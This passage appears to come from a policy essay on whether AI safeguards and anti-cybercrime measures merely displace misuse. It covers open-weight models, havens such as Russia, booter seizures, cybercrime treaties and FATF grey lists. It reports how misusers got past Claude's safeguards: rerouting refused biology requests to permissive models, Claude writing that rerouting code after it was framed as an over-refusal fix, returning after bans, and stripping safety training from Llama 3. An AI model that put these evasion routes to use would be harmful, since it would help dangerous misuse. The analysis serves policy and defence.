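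The weakest-link rule should apply more strictly to hosts of open-weight models than to anyone else. Hosts of the same model offer the same capability, so a misuser loses nothing by choosing the one with weaker safeguards. If only one host screened everything, it would mostly protect its own reputation.

A misuser can also run a model without a host. Researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. Running a big model costs much more. Balston estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. By comparison, the whole campaign against the 1,200 shops used about $5,000 of AI. A group that could rent the machines for a single day at the monthly rate would pay a little over £1,000. The price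 is therefore no real barrier to an organized gang, but most criminals have good reason to let a host run the model.

### How far open-weight models lag

A misuser who chooses an open-weight model usually gives up some ability. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is still the latest. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task and expected it to shrink quickly. The lag may have shrunk as expected, but AISI looked only at hacking, and the lag for virology or fraud could be different.

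If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, should have appeared between early August and early November. The NCSC saw attacks rise from September, but its account doesn't support a link between the two. The NCSC says the attackers are exploiting no new kinds of weakness and their tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

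Falling cost explains the rise better. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5 on tasks that both could do. Someone paying for a modest task themselves has good reason to choose DeepSeek, so it is puzzling that so many people still misuse Claude.

### What people did when Claude refused

The best evidence on switching between models comes from biology, where Anthropic's newest models restrict a wide range of questions. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

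The platform's developers knew that refusals bothered their customers, so they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Their test for this change used the kind of request Claude normally rejects, and it failed if the request reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists it describes intended harm.

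The weakest-link view predicts this for the requests that Claude refused. For everything else, the operator got around a ban to use Claude, even though a permissive model was already connected. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent biology requests elsewhere, because the developers had described the code as a fix for excessive refusals.

Another researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic thinks the two models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design. Here the least guarded models were also the least able, and the safeguards did much of what Anthropic wanted. They were less effective in another case, in which somebody going through a reseller with about a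 dozen customers got Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft in about an hour a complete grant application on evading immunity to orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox.

Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's best-guarded models, appear in only one of the misuse cases, which involved distillation (training a model on another model's answers). This is limited evidence that misusers avoid the strongest safeguards, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three of the nine months that Anthropic covers, and misuse that got past the safeguards could also have got past the investigators.

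Claude refused surveillance requests much less, and the misusers kept using it. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies had 16 accounts between them. Claude turned down their explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but it helped with much of their surveillance software. Misusers can evidently also build a system with a guarded model and then run it on an unguarded one. In Mali, a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished system runs on local models on the customer's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but it could not switch off the system.

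A company's models can be strict about viruses and lenient about software for tracking dissidents, so it makes little sense to call a whole model well guarded or badly guarded. The weakest-link rule describes the virus cases fairly well, because refusals in those cases sent people elsewhere. It explains little about the surveillance cases, where Claude's refusals gave people less reason to leave.

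### Why guarded models still attract misusers

The simplest explanation is that a stronger model can be more useful to a misuser even if it refuses some requests. Suppose the best closed model would complete a misuser's task 60% of the time if it never refused, while an open-weight model with no safeguards completes it 25% of the time. If the closed model's safeguards stop half of all attempts, the misuser still succeeds 30% of the time with it, more often than with the open-weight model. The misuser can do better still by trying the closed model first and sending whatever it refuses to the open-weight one, as the virology platform did.

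| Attempts that the closed model's safeguards stop | Closed model alone | Closed first, open-weight for refusals | The same, once the open-weight model reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 30% | 42.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 6% | 28.5% | 51% |
| All | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Even perfect safeguards on the closed model only bring the misuser down to what the open-weight model can do. That is a drop of 35 percentage points at first and 10 once the open-weight model has improved. Contrary to the strict weakest-link view, the safeguards do reduce harm, but by less as the open-weight model catches up.

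Getting hold of a closed model also takes effort and risks a ban. If that is as bad for the misuser as losing 5 percentage points of their chance of success, they should try the closed model first only if its safeguards stop fewer than about 86% of attempts. Once the open-weight model's chance of success reaches 50%, safeguards that stop half of attempts are enough to make the misuser skip the closed model. A company might then credit its safeguards for a fall in misuse that happened because open-weight models improved.

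Some people go to great lengths to use the best models. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes hackers linked to China who used or tried to use free software to open premium accounts automatically, or to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models.

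Misusers may also turn to pooled trial accounts and stolen keys to get AI for free, not only to get the best model. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at somebody else's expense, and avoid detection because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. DeepSeek's low price is no advantage to someone with a stolen key. Several of the Russian and Chinese users whom Anthropic caught had hidden their locations because the company doesn't serve their countries, and they would have needed to do so even if Claude refused nothing.

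Habit probably also explains a good deal of misusers' choice of model. Google finds that attackers mostly use AI as ordinary people do, to look things up and solve technical problems. Almost any model is good enough for that, and people tend to use the one they already have. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The makers of PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, had it consult one of Google's lightweight Gemini models to decide where to tap on the victim's screen. An open-weight model could presumably have done this, and choosing Gemini instead gave Google a chance to disable the program.

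The third explanation is that safeguards miss a lot. Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed unevenly against Chinese security agencies that were monitoring dissidents. In one case Claude refused at first but later complied, and in another it complied over many sessions without anyone stepping in. Some misuse also looks almost the same as ordinary use. A Russian buyer of goods with military uses asked Claude for price inquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which thousands of honest companies also need.

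I think missed misuse explains most of the surveillance and procurement cases, since those people met little resistance and had no reason to leave. It can't explain the operator who came back after a ban, or the attacks on thirty AI companies. The appeal of a stronger model or of free access is a more convincing explanation for those. Habit fits routine hacking and fraud best. If it is common there, that is encouraging, because people who use a model out of habit may give up or make mistakes when it refuses them, even though a laxer one is available.

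### Proposals for open-weight models

Balston wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely, and wants police, policymakers and researchers to build the necessary relationships and skills now. A company that runs a closed model can ban a user and may hold records that help the police. With open-weight models, the police may have to go to whoever hosts the model or rents out the chips.

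This seems sensible while strong open-weight models are expensive to run, since most misusers will need one of those companies. But that may not last. If the cost of running a given level of ability fell tenfold a year, the rate assumed for training in the earlier made-up example, £31,000 a month would become £310 after two years, and a misuser could do without a host. Until then, requiring every host to run a classifier would be fairly cheap, because developers already publish classifiers that work with any model. The rule would have to cover hosts in nearly every country, though, or misusers would move to those it left out.

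Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered release system in which developers publish a model's files only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and keep more dangerous models under tighter control. They have little faith in licenses, which can forbid misuse but are hard to enforce. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the license prohibited it. The European Union's code of practice also encourages developers to put safeguards in place before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

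A tiered system has the same problem as any other minimum standard. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The system would still have some value if that company's model was a year behind the rest.

*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how open-source AI is spreading among malicious non-state groups and why policy has not kept up. The UN is a natural place to discuss this, since no single government can set a minimum standard for every developer and host. But because the UN works by persuasion, it will probably have the least effect on the countries that most need to change.

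*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen, all specific enough to be proven wrong. Recording predictions beforehand is useful because people will tend to see their own theories confirmed after an attack. The weakest-link view implies that the attackers will have used the least guarded model that was capable enough. Given the cases so far, it would not be surprising if they had used two or three models, including one whose provider had refused them. A single attack would be weak evidence either way, because the first group to succeed may not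 be much like later ones.

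## Countries that shelter cybercriminals and whether crime moves to them

AI companies can see the accounts that misusers open with them. The police have less information, because offenders usually work through other people's computers in other countries. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from an earlier study, in which someone in Romania controls hijacked computers, mostly in the United States, that send spam around the world with links to fake websites in China. Anyone who relied on the spam's sending addresses would blame the United States.

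To test the weakest-link view and the displacement objection, we need to know where offenders live and what they do when some countries get stricter.

### Where offenders live

Bruce and colleagues contacted 245 investigators and intelligence officers who track cybercriminals and have at least five years' experience, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. For each of five kinds of cybercrime, experts could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. They rated the offenders in each country they named from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A source was the country where offenders were based, whatever their nationality, and the survey excluded attacks by governments.

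Bruce and colleagues scored each country for each kind of crime by multiplying its average rating by the share of experts who named it, then by ten. A country that every expert named and rated 10 would score 100. They calculated the overall score the same way across all five kinds.

| Country | Overall | Technical services | Attacks and extortion | Data theft | Scams | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
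| Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 31.3 |
| China | 27.9 | 40.2 | 24.2 | 34.9 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 30.4 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 14.9 |
| Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| North Korea | 10.6 | 8.7 | 25.3 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 21.6 |

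The experts named 97 countries at least once, but the scores drop quickly down the ranking. India, in tenth place, scores 6.1, and Moldova, in fifteenth, scores 2.6.

These scores depend heavily on which countries experts think of. Ghana's offenders got a higher average rating for impact than Ukraine's, 8.57 against 8.37, yet Ghana's overall score is only 3.6. The ratings imply that experts named Ukraine in about 44% of the cases where they could have, and Ghana in about 5%. Thirty-nine of the experts came from Europe and 27 from North America, but only eight came from Africa and three from South America, and the survey was in English. A cybercrime hub that mostly harms Africans or South Americans could therefore score too low. The survey is also five years old, so it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of AI models that can hack.

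The index doesn't distinguish offenders the police pursue from those they ignore, so a high score doesn't make a country a safe haven. The United States ranks fourth and the United Kingdom eighth, and both imprison hackers.

Countries specialize in different kinds of cybercrime. Nigeria leads in scams and scores low for technical work, Russia and Ukraine do the reverse, and Britain's best-known specialty is money laundering. This counts against the idea that offenders simply gather wherever the law is weakest, because we would then expect the same few lawless places to lead in everything. Bruce and colleagues conclude that cybercrime has a strong local dimension. Most offenders probably work where they already live, with skills and contacts they picked up there. A lax country can still endanger everyone, but mainly through the offenders it already has.

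### How a safe haven works

Russia is the clearest case of a country that could act against cybercriminals and mostly doesn't. Its constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, so a Russian hacker at home has to fear only Russian prosecutors. The usual account is of an unwritten bargain in which the gangs leave Russian targets alone and the police leave the gangs alone. Bruce and colleagues likewise think that corrupt officials may protect offenders in some countries that rank high for cybercrime, and that some of these offenders may also work for the state.

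Ransomware provides a way to check whether the bargain holds. It locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs also steal the files and name victims on a "leak site" to pressure them. IntelFusions' *Extortion crew hits Russian firms and flags who paid* (2026) is based on 7,576 leak-site claims over twelve months. Russia accounted for 0.3% of them, or about 23, and ranked 43rd among target countries, although it has about 2% of the world economy. Of the 83 groups that posted at least ten claims, only Audit Team, a small newcomer, listed more victims in Russia than in any other country. Ten of its 24 victims were Russian, so all other groups together listed only about 13 Russian victims.

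Russian companies still suffer many ransomware attacks. The Russian security company F6 counted more than 220 inside the country between January and May 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры запросили у российской финансовой компании рекордные 304 млн рублей выкупа*). In one of them, the attackers demanded a record 304 million rubles from a financial company. F6's five-month total is nearly ten times the number listed on leak sites for a whole year. So the bargain seems to protect Russia much better from the big gangs that run leak sites than from other attackers. Some of these other attackers may have political motives, since Russia is at war, or may never publish their victims' names.

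Russia is a weak link with little reason to change, because the gangs it shelters attack other countries. Like country B in the earlier example, it suffers almost no harm from the attacks, and stopping the gangs may even leave it worse off if they are useful to its intelligence services. Its police are already capable, so offering to train them would not address the problem.

A country that shelters cybercriminals can protect them only while they stay inside its borders. Maksim Silnikov, who wrote the ransomware Ransom Cartel, fled Spain but was caught before reaching home, and in August 2026 a Russian news site reported that he had been sentenced to 16 years in the United States (Antipov (2026), in *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома*). Countries that do cooperate can therefore make a haven more confining by arresting offenders who travel. An offender who can't safely travel abroad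 has less to spend the money on, though this probably discourages newcomers more than people who are already wanted.

In parts of Southeast Asia, the authorities often can't stop online scams, or local officials profit from allowing them. Gangs in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar run compounds of offices and dormitories where workers pose online as lovers or investment advisers. Many of the workers answered false job advertisements and can't leave. Militias control much of Myanmar's border with Thailand, so the government could not easily close the compounds there even if it tried. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet service to several places just across the border, and the militias then released roughly 7,000 people. Compounds with generators and satellite internet kept operating.

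Raids on such compounds can scatter the business without ending it, because the bosses and the money cross borders more easily than the workers do. Moving is still expensive, since a gang needs new buildings, guards and contacts in local government. The Cambodian scam network that OpenAI disrupted was already using ChatGPT, and a gang that used AI for most of its chats with victims would need fewer workers and could move more cheaply and quickly after a raid.

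### Ransoms, arrests and regrouping

Governments that can't arrest a gang in Russia can still try to reduce its income. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025. That was 8% less than in 2024, even though claimed attacks rose by about 50%, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%.

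Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The median payment, however, rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, so it must have been about $13,000 the year before. If the shares refer to claimed attacks, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024, and the average payment rose by about 36%. The median rose much more than the average, which suggests that small payments declined fastest.

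The drop in total income may disappear when the estimate is revised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* says that the 2025 figure will probably approach or exceed $900 million once Chainalysis has traced more payments. An 8% fall to $820 million implies about $891 million for 2024, so a revision of that size would erase the drop. Income per claimed attack would still be down by a third. However, the attack figures come from the gangs' own claims, and if gangs exaggerate their successes, the share of victims who pay looks smaller than it is.

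Each refusal to pay a ransom helps other potential victims a little by making the crime less profitable, so refusing works like a summation good, and it needs no cooperation from the haven. So far, though, gangs have responded to lower income per attack by attacking more and changing their methods. Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, warns in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that several groups now telephone senior partners at American law firms, using details from the firms' websites, to trick them into giving up data. It predicts that most of the 100 largest American law firms will be hit. Coveware also sells protection against this danger, and its warning was an open letter meant to alarm.

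Police action has broken up some groups without clearly shrinking the ransomware business. LockBit, which leased its ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransom, was the most active group of 2024, according to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*. After sustained police pressure, it fell to 35th in 2025. Qilin took first place and named more than 40 victims in every month of that year except January. LockBit's customers could presumably lease ransomware from another group, but the change in rankings doesn't prove that they moved to Qilin.

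Governments are still acting against ransomware groups. *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (Virtual Routes, 2026) lists 20 new entries for July to September 2026 in a tracker of official actions against ransomware. Among the latest is a September 30 operation against a group called KillSec. Political cooperation looks weaker. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international coalition of governments, met in Singapore in October with little publicity. *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pérez-Alonso, 2026) asks whether the coalition still has the momentum to deal with a changing threat.

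### Attacks on countries that joined a treaty

The best-known test of displacement uses the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention. Countries that join it agree to outlaw hacking and similar crimes, to give their police the power to obtain electronic evidence, and to help with one another's investigations. They may make reservations, which are formal statements that they won't apply certain parts.

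*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) compared denial-of-service attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. These attacks flood a computer or website with so much traffic that it stops working. Twenty-three of the countries enforced the Convention on Cybercrime at some point in those years. The study measured the number of attacked addresses per internet-connected computer in each country, and controlled for lasting differences between countries, each country's trend, and changes in its wealth, domestic laws and quality of government.

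Attacks fell by at least 11.8% in countries that enforced the convention. In its summary of the research, HKUST, Hui's university, puts the fall at up to 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations. Twelve of the 23 had made reservations, and countries that enforced the convention with reservations saw no decline. Refusing to preserve stored computer data at another country's request mattered in particular. Internet companies routinely delete their logs, so foreign police often can't trace an attacker unless the data is preserved.

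The effect took several years to build up. Hui and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms, which convert to these percentages:

| Year of enforcement | Fall in attacks, compared with no enforcement |
|---|---|
| First | 19% |
| Second | 24% |
| Third | 38% |
| Fourth | 67% |

A real deterrent might well work this way, as police learn to use their powers and offenders hear about them. But only countries that had joined by 2005 could reach a fourth year by 2008, so the last figure depends on a few early members that may have been unusual. In 2004, attacks on enforcing countries were about 28% higher than the model otherwise predicted. In a separate test, countries that began enforcing in 2006 ended up with about 44% fewer attacks than non-enforcing countries, which is reassuring because the enforcing countries in that test all started in the same year.

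The evidence of displacement is that attacks went up in non-enforcing countries. Countries whose networks were closely connected to those of enforcing countries had more attacks if they did not enforce the convention, and fewer if they did. We would expect this pattern if attackers moved to nearby targets when a treaty made their first choice riskier.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit was lost this way. According to HKUST, Hui and colleagues calculate that enforcement could have spared 96 victims per country per day. If that were true of all 23 enforcing countries, about 27 extra victims a day in each of the other 83 would cancel the gain. Hui and colleagues think the effect on cybercrime is ambiguous at best without worldwide enforcement.

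This result is based on a count of victims, so it shows which countries attackers targeted but not where they lived. A treaty member was a riskier target because its police could ask other members for evidence, and attackers apparently turned to targets whose police could not. That makes non-enforcing countries look more like the undefended shops in the earlier example than like havens. Many attackers may also have lived in the country they attacked, in which case enforcement may have stopped some local offenders without moving anyone.

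Hui and colleagues collected posts from hacker forums that fit both readings. One person asked whether the police in Pakistan would make an arrest over the hacking of a foreign website. Another advised using a proxy, a computer that relays traffic, in a different country, because its owner would not have to obey foreign police. The people in these examples expected to stay at home and send their traffic through countries with lax enforcement, which costs a few dollars and takes minutes. The posts are a poor guide to the law, since one of them says that hackers in China face execution, but deterrence depends on what offenders believe about the law.

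### Seizing attack-for-hire sites

Many people who launch denial-of-service attacks buy them from websites known as booters, which sell subscriptions from a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. American, British and Dutch police have seized dozens of these sites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened after the seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose which sites to seize.

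On December 14, 2022, the FBI took over 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of all those operating. Police also arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. On May 5, 2023, police seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost addresses in December. Of the first 48 booters, 25 returned under a new address, half of these within 19 hours. All 11 in the second group returned, half within 42 hours. Booters that were seized twice typically came back online about an hour after registering a new address, so their operators had apparently learned to prepare.

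Not all customers moved to the replacement sites. Before the first seizures, the 49 addresses had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacements settled at about 5,000, a drop that Vu and colleagues estimate at 80–90%. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also used fake booters to tell visitors they were breaking the law, and these drew 7,001 visits in about two months. After both waves of seizures, all the sites together had about 4,000 visits a day.

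Attacks fell by much less than visits did. Vu and colleagues used four counts, because nobody sees every attack. Two come from decoys, computers that imitate the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic. One comes from the security company NETSCOUT, and the last is the number the booters claimed on their own websites. The final column converts Vu and colleagues' estimates to percentages.

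| Count | Weekly attacks before December 2022 | Weekly attacks afterward | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, the type booters mostly use | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own claims | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues estimate that worldwide attacks fell by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. Part of the fall may be due to the holidays, because two of the four counts also dropped at Christmas 2021, when the police took no comparable action. The seizures of May 2023 had no statistically significant effect on any count.

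By the Hopscotch figures, 20,000 fewer attacks a week for six weeks would mean 120,000 attacks prevented, or about 5% of a year's total. This is an upper limit, since attacks probably recovered gradually. But the reduction is well above zero, so most of the missing customers did not find another way to attack during those weeks.

After that, the replacement was nearly complete. The seized booters never won back their visitors, so the new attacks must have come from elsewhere. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters claimed, survived both waves but did not grow faster than before. Demand survived too, and Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mostly to new, small booters.

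The police had tried something similar at Christmas 2018, when the FBI seized 15 web addresses. For *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) watched traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what to look for. Traffic from booters to the machines they use as amplifiers dropped at once, but there was no significant change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, used decoys instead and found that the same seizures cut attacks by 39% for about two months. Decoys count attacks of any size, whereas Kopp and colleagues looked only for large ones. Booters' ordinary customers mostly buy small attacks, so the decoys are probably the better measure of their attacks.

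Collier and colleagues also separated the results by victims' country. Attacks fell by 49% in the United States and 41% in the United Kingdom but did not change significantly in Russia. Gaming services tend to match players with others in their own country, so a victim's country is a fair guide to the attacker's. The FBI therefore seems to have stopped many customers in countries that cooperated with it and hardly any in Russia. If offenders had switched from American to Russian targets, attacks on Russia might have increased, but they did not rise significantly.

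Evidence about the sellers better supports the weakest-link view. After the 2018 seizures, one booter's share of the attacks that booters claimed grew to more than 60%. It operated from outside the United States, and the FBI had not yet made it a priority. American companies had registered 88% of the addresses seized in the 2022 wave, but only 69% of those seized in May 2023. The second group contained just 13 addresses, too few to be sure of a trend, but the drop is consistent with the weakest-link view.

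Arrests alone did little to reduce attacks. Collier and colleagues examined five campaigns with 45 arrests in four countries. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no detectable effect on attacks. Arresting four people behind Webstresser, then the most popular booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks), cut attacks by about 25% for two weeks. Over the same period, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had made the arrests, rose by 144%, apparently in retaliation. Booter operators outside the United States and Europe told the researchers they felt fairly safe.

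### Advertisements for beginners

A much cheaper measure targeted the customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google advertisements telling people aged 16 to 24 in Britain who searched for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on Britain had been climbing steadily but stayed flat during the campaign, while attacks on the United States continued to climb. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Collier and colleagues. Vu and colleagues note that the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

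The rise in America is not evidence of displacement. Attacks there were already increasing, and a British teenager who gives up on booters has no obvious reason to attack an American instead. The case suggests that some crime is easy to prevent outright, because many buyers are young, inexperienced and unsure whether they are committing a crime. People who don't hide where they are are also unlikely to look for a safe haven, and Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy and none came through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

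Later campaigns did not work as well. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven of them in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal in 2021 and 2022. They found mixed effects and concluded that such campaigns do not clearly reduce attacks in the short term. The British result therefore rests on one campaign in one country, although the campaign was cheap enough to be worth trying again.

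### What actually moved

Hui and colleagues studied weak targets, and Vu and colleagues studied weak hosts, meaning the sites and internet companies that sellers depend on. Their results should not be added together. Hui and colleagues found that some attacks moved to countries outside the treaty, but could not determine what share. Vu and colleagues found that supply recovered within weeks, but most of the customers who disappeared from the old sites did not turn up at the same sellers' new ones. Neither study found that all the prevented crime immediately moved elsewhere, and neither tracked offenders who moved to another country.

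Denial-of-service attacks may also be a special case, because they are cheap, the customers are often bored teenagers, and replacement sellers are easy to find online. A ransomware gang in Russia has more to lose by moving and less reason to move, because it is already in a haven, while a fraud gang that has just lost its compound has every reason to move. The amount of displacement therefore probably depends on how committed the offenders are. That would help explain why the first seizures drove out 23 of the 48 booters for good and the second drove out none of the 11, since the less committed operators had already left.

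The closest parallel to booters in AI misuse is the illegal resale of access to Claude and other models. Many small booters pass requests to a larger one instead of generating attacks themselves, and Vu and colleagues found that ten wholesalers handled 97% of the requests that reached the seized sites this way. Illegal resellers of model access work similarly. If a few large ones supply most of the rest, closing them all on the same day could do far more than banning accounts one by one. Experience with booters suggests that the benefit would last weeks, so the police would have to repeat the closures.

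### Two rival treaties

If attackers avoid countries whose police can get help from abroad, more countries should join a treaty that provides that help. One such treaty, the Budapest Convention, has been growing. Rwanda became its 78th member in January 2025, and Brazil and Nigeria had joined a few years before, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). Nigeria's membership is especially useful because the country has the highest score for scams in the World Cybercrime Index. Russia and China have not joined.

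Russia proposed a different treaty in 2017. The UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and countries signed it in Hanoi the following year. As of March 2026, 74 had signed and only Qatar had ratified it, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it.

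Supporters of the UN Cybercrime Convention want a treaty that covers nearly every country, including those that will never join one written in Europe. Human rights groups, technology companies and many academics object that it would help repressive governments spy on people. The treaty covers evidence for a wide range of crimes that merely involve a computer, and it largely leaves each country to decide how to protect human rights. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that the treaty put state security ahead of human rights from the start. Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi* says that the Budapest Convention, the European treaty, has stronger safeguards, clearer guidance, and oversight through bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights.

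Hui and colleagues' findings make this dispute harder to settle, because the clause that mattered most for deterring attackers, a duty to preserve data for foreign police, is also one of the most dangerous. It helps police trace a gang that has locked a hospital's computers, but it can equally help a government trace a critic who has fled abroad. A country that wants to help catch the gang without exposing the critic has to be able to refuse some requests, and countries that shelter cybercriminals can use any ground for refusal as an excuse.

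The UN treaty probably would not do much about Russia itself. A government that has chosen to shelter gangs can ratify a treaty and then answer requests slowly or not at all, and no court can force it to comply. The treaty could help more with countries that want to cooperate but lack the laws to do so. Most of these could join the Budapest Convention instead, and Rwanda and Nigeria already have. The UN treaty mainly adds the countries that refused to join Budapest. These countries are the least likely to give up their gangs, and their requests for data worry the treaty's critics most.

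## Money-laundering grey lists and whether pressure lifts the weakest countries

Governments usually face no penalty for answering foreign police slowly or never, but those that tolerate dirty money can be put on a public list that worries foreign bankers and investors. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, keeps this list. Ransomware gangs and scam compounds have to launder what they take, so the list matters for cybercrime too. It is also a rare case in which governments have pressed weak countries for many years and researchers have tried to measure the result.

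The G7 governments created FATF in 1989 to target the profits of the drug trade. Its 40 recommendations require, for example, that banks find out who really owns an account and report suspicious payments. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most non-member countries.

### From evaluation to listing

The process starts when experts from other governments and international organizations evaluate a country. They compare its laws with the 40 recommendations, then visit to see whether the laws work in practice. They rate 11 outcomes, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low. A low rating means that the country achieves the outcome barely or not at all, according to the website FinIntegrity. Under the current rules, experts evaluate each country about every six years, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce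 a risk based time sensitive evaluation cycle*.

Under FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, what happens to a country next depends on its ratings. Most countries only have to report on their progress, some under closer watch. Those that need fundamental improvements enter a review that can end in listing. A country enters this review if it is rated low on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate on nine with at least two rated low. Other countries have three years to fix their most important problems before they risk public listing.

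FATF doesn't actively review every country that meets these criteria. Since October 2024 it has given priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion, Business Standard reported. It doesn't review the poorest countries, which the UN calls "least developed", unless they pose a significant risk, and it can give the ones it reviews two years to improve. FATF (2024) expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its list.

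If a country makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with its government, which publicly commits to the plan at a high political level. The country then joins the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. Four countries joined in 2026, each 17 to 20 months after its evaluation was adopted, judging by the dates in FATF's *grey list* (2026).

The plans are specific. Kuwait must get estate agents and dealers in precious metals to report suspicious deals, make its register of company owners accurate, and investigate more laundering through cash carried across its borders. Laos, one of the countries with scam compounds, has nine tasks, one of which is to supervise casinos, banks and other firms in its special economic zones more closely.

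FATF's members meet every February, June and October and review each listed country's progress. When they judge that a country has substantially completed its plan, inspectors visit to check that the reforms have begun and are continuing, and that politicians still support them. The members can remove the country at a later meeting. Four countries reached the inspection stage in June 2026 and left the list on October 30.

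| Country | Committed to a plan | Months on the list by October 30, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | 24 | Removed |
| Monaco | June 2024 | 28 | Removed |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | 36 | Removed |
| DR Congo | October 2022 | 48 | Removed |
| Cameroon | June 2023 | 40 | Still listed, all deadlines missed |
| Haiti | June 2021 | 64 | Still listed, all deadlines missed |

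### Who is on the lists

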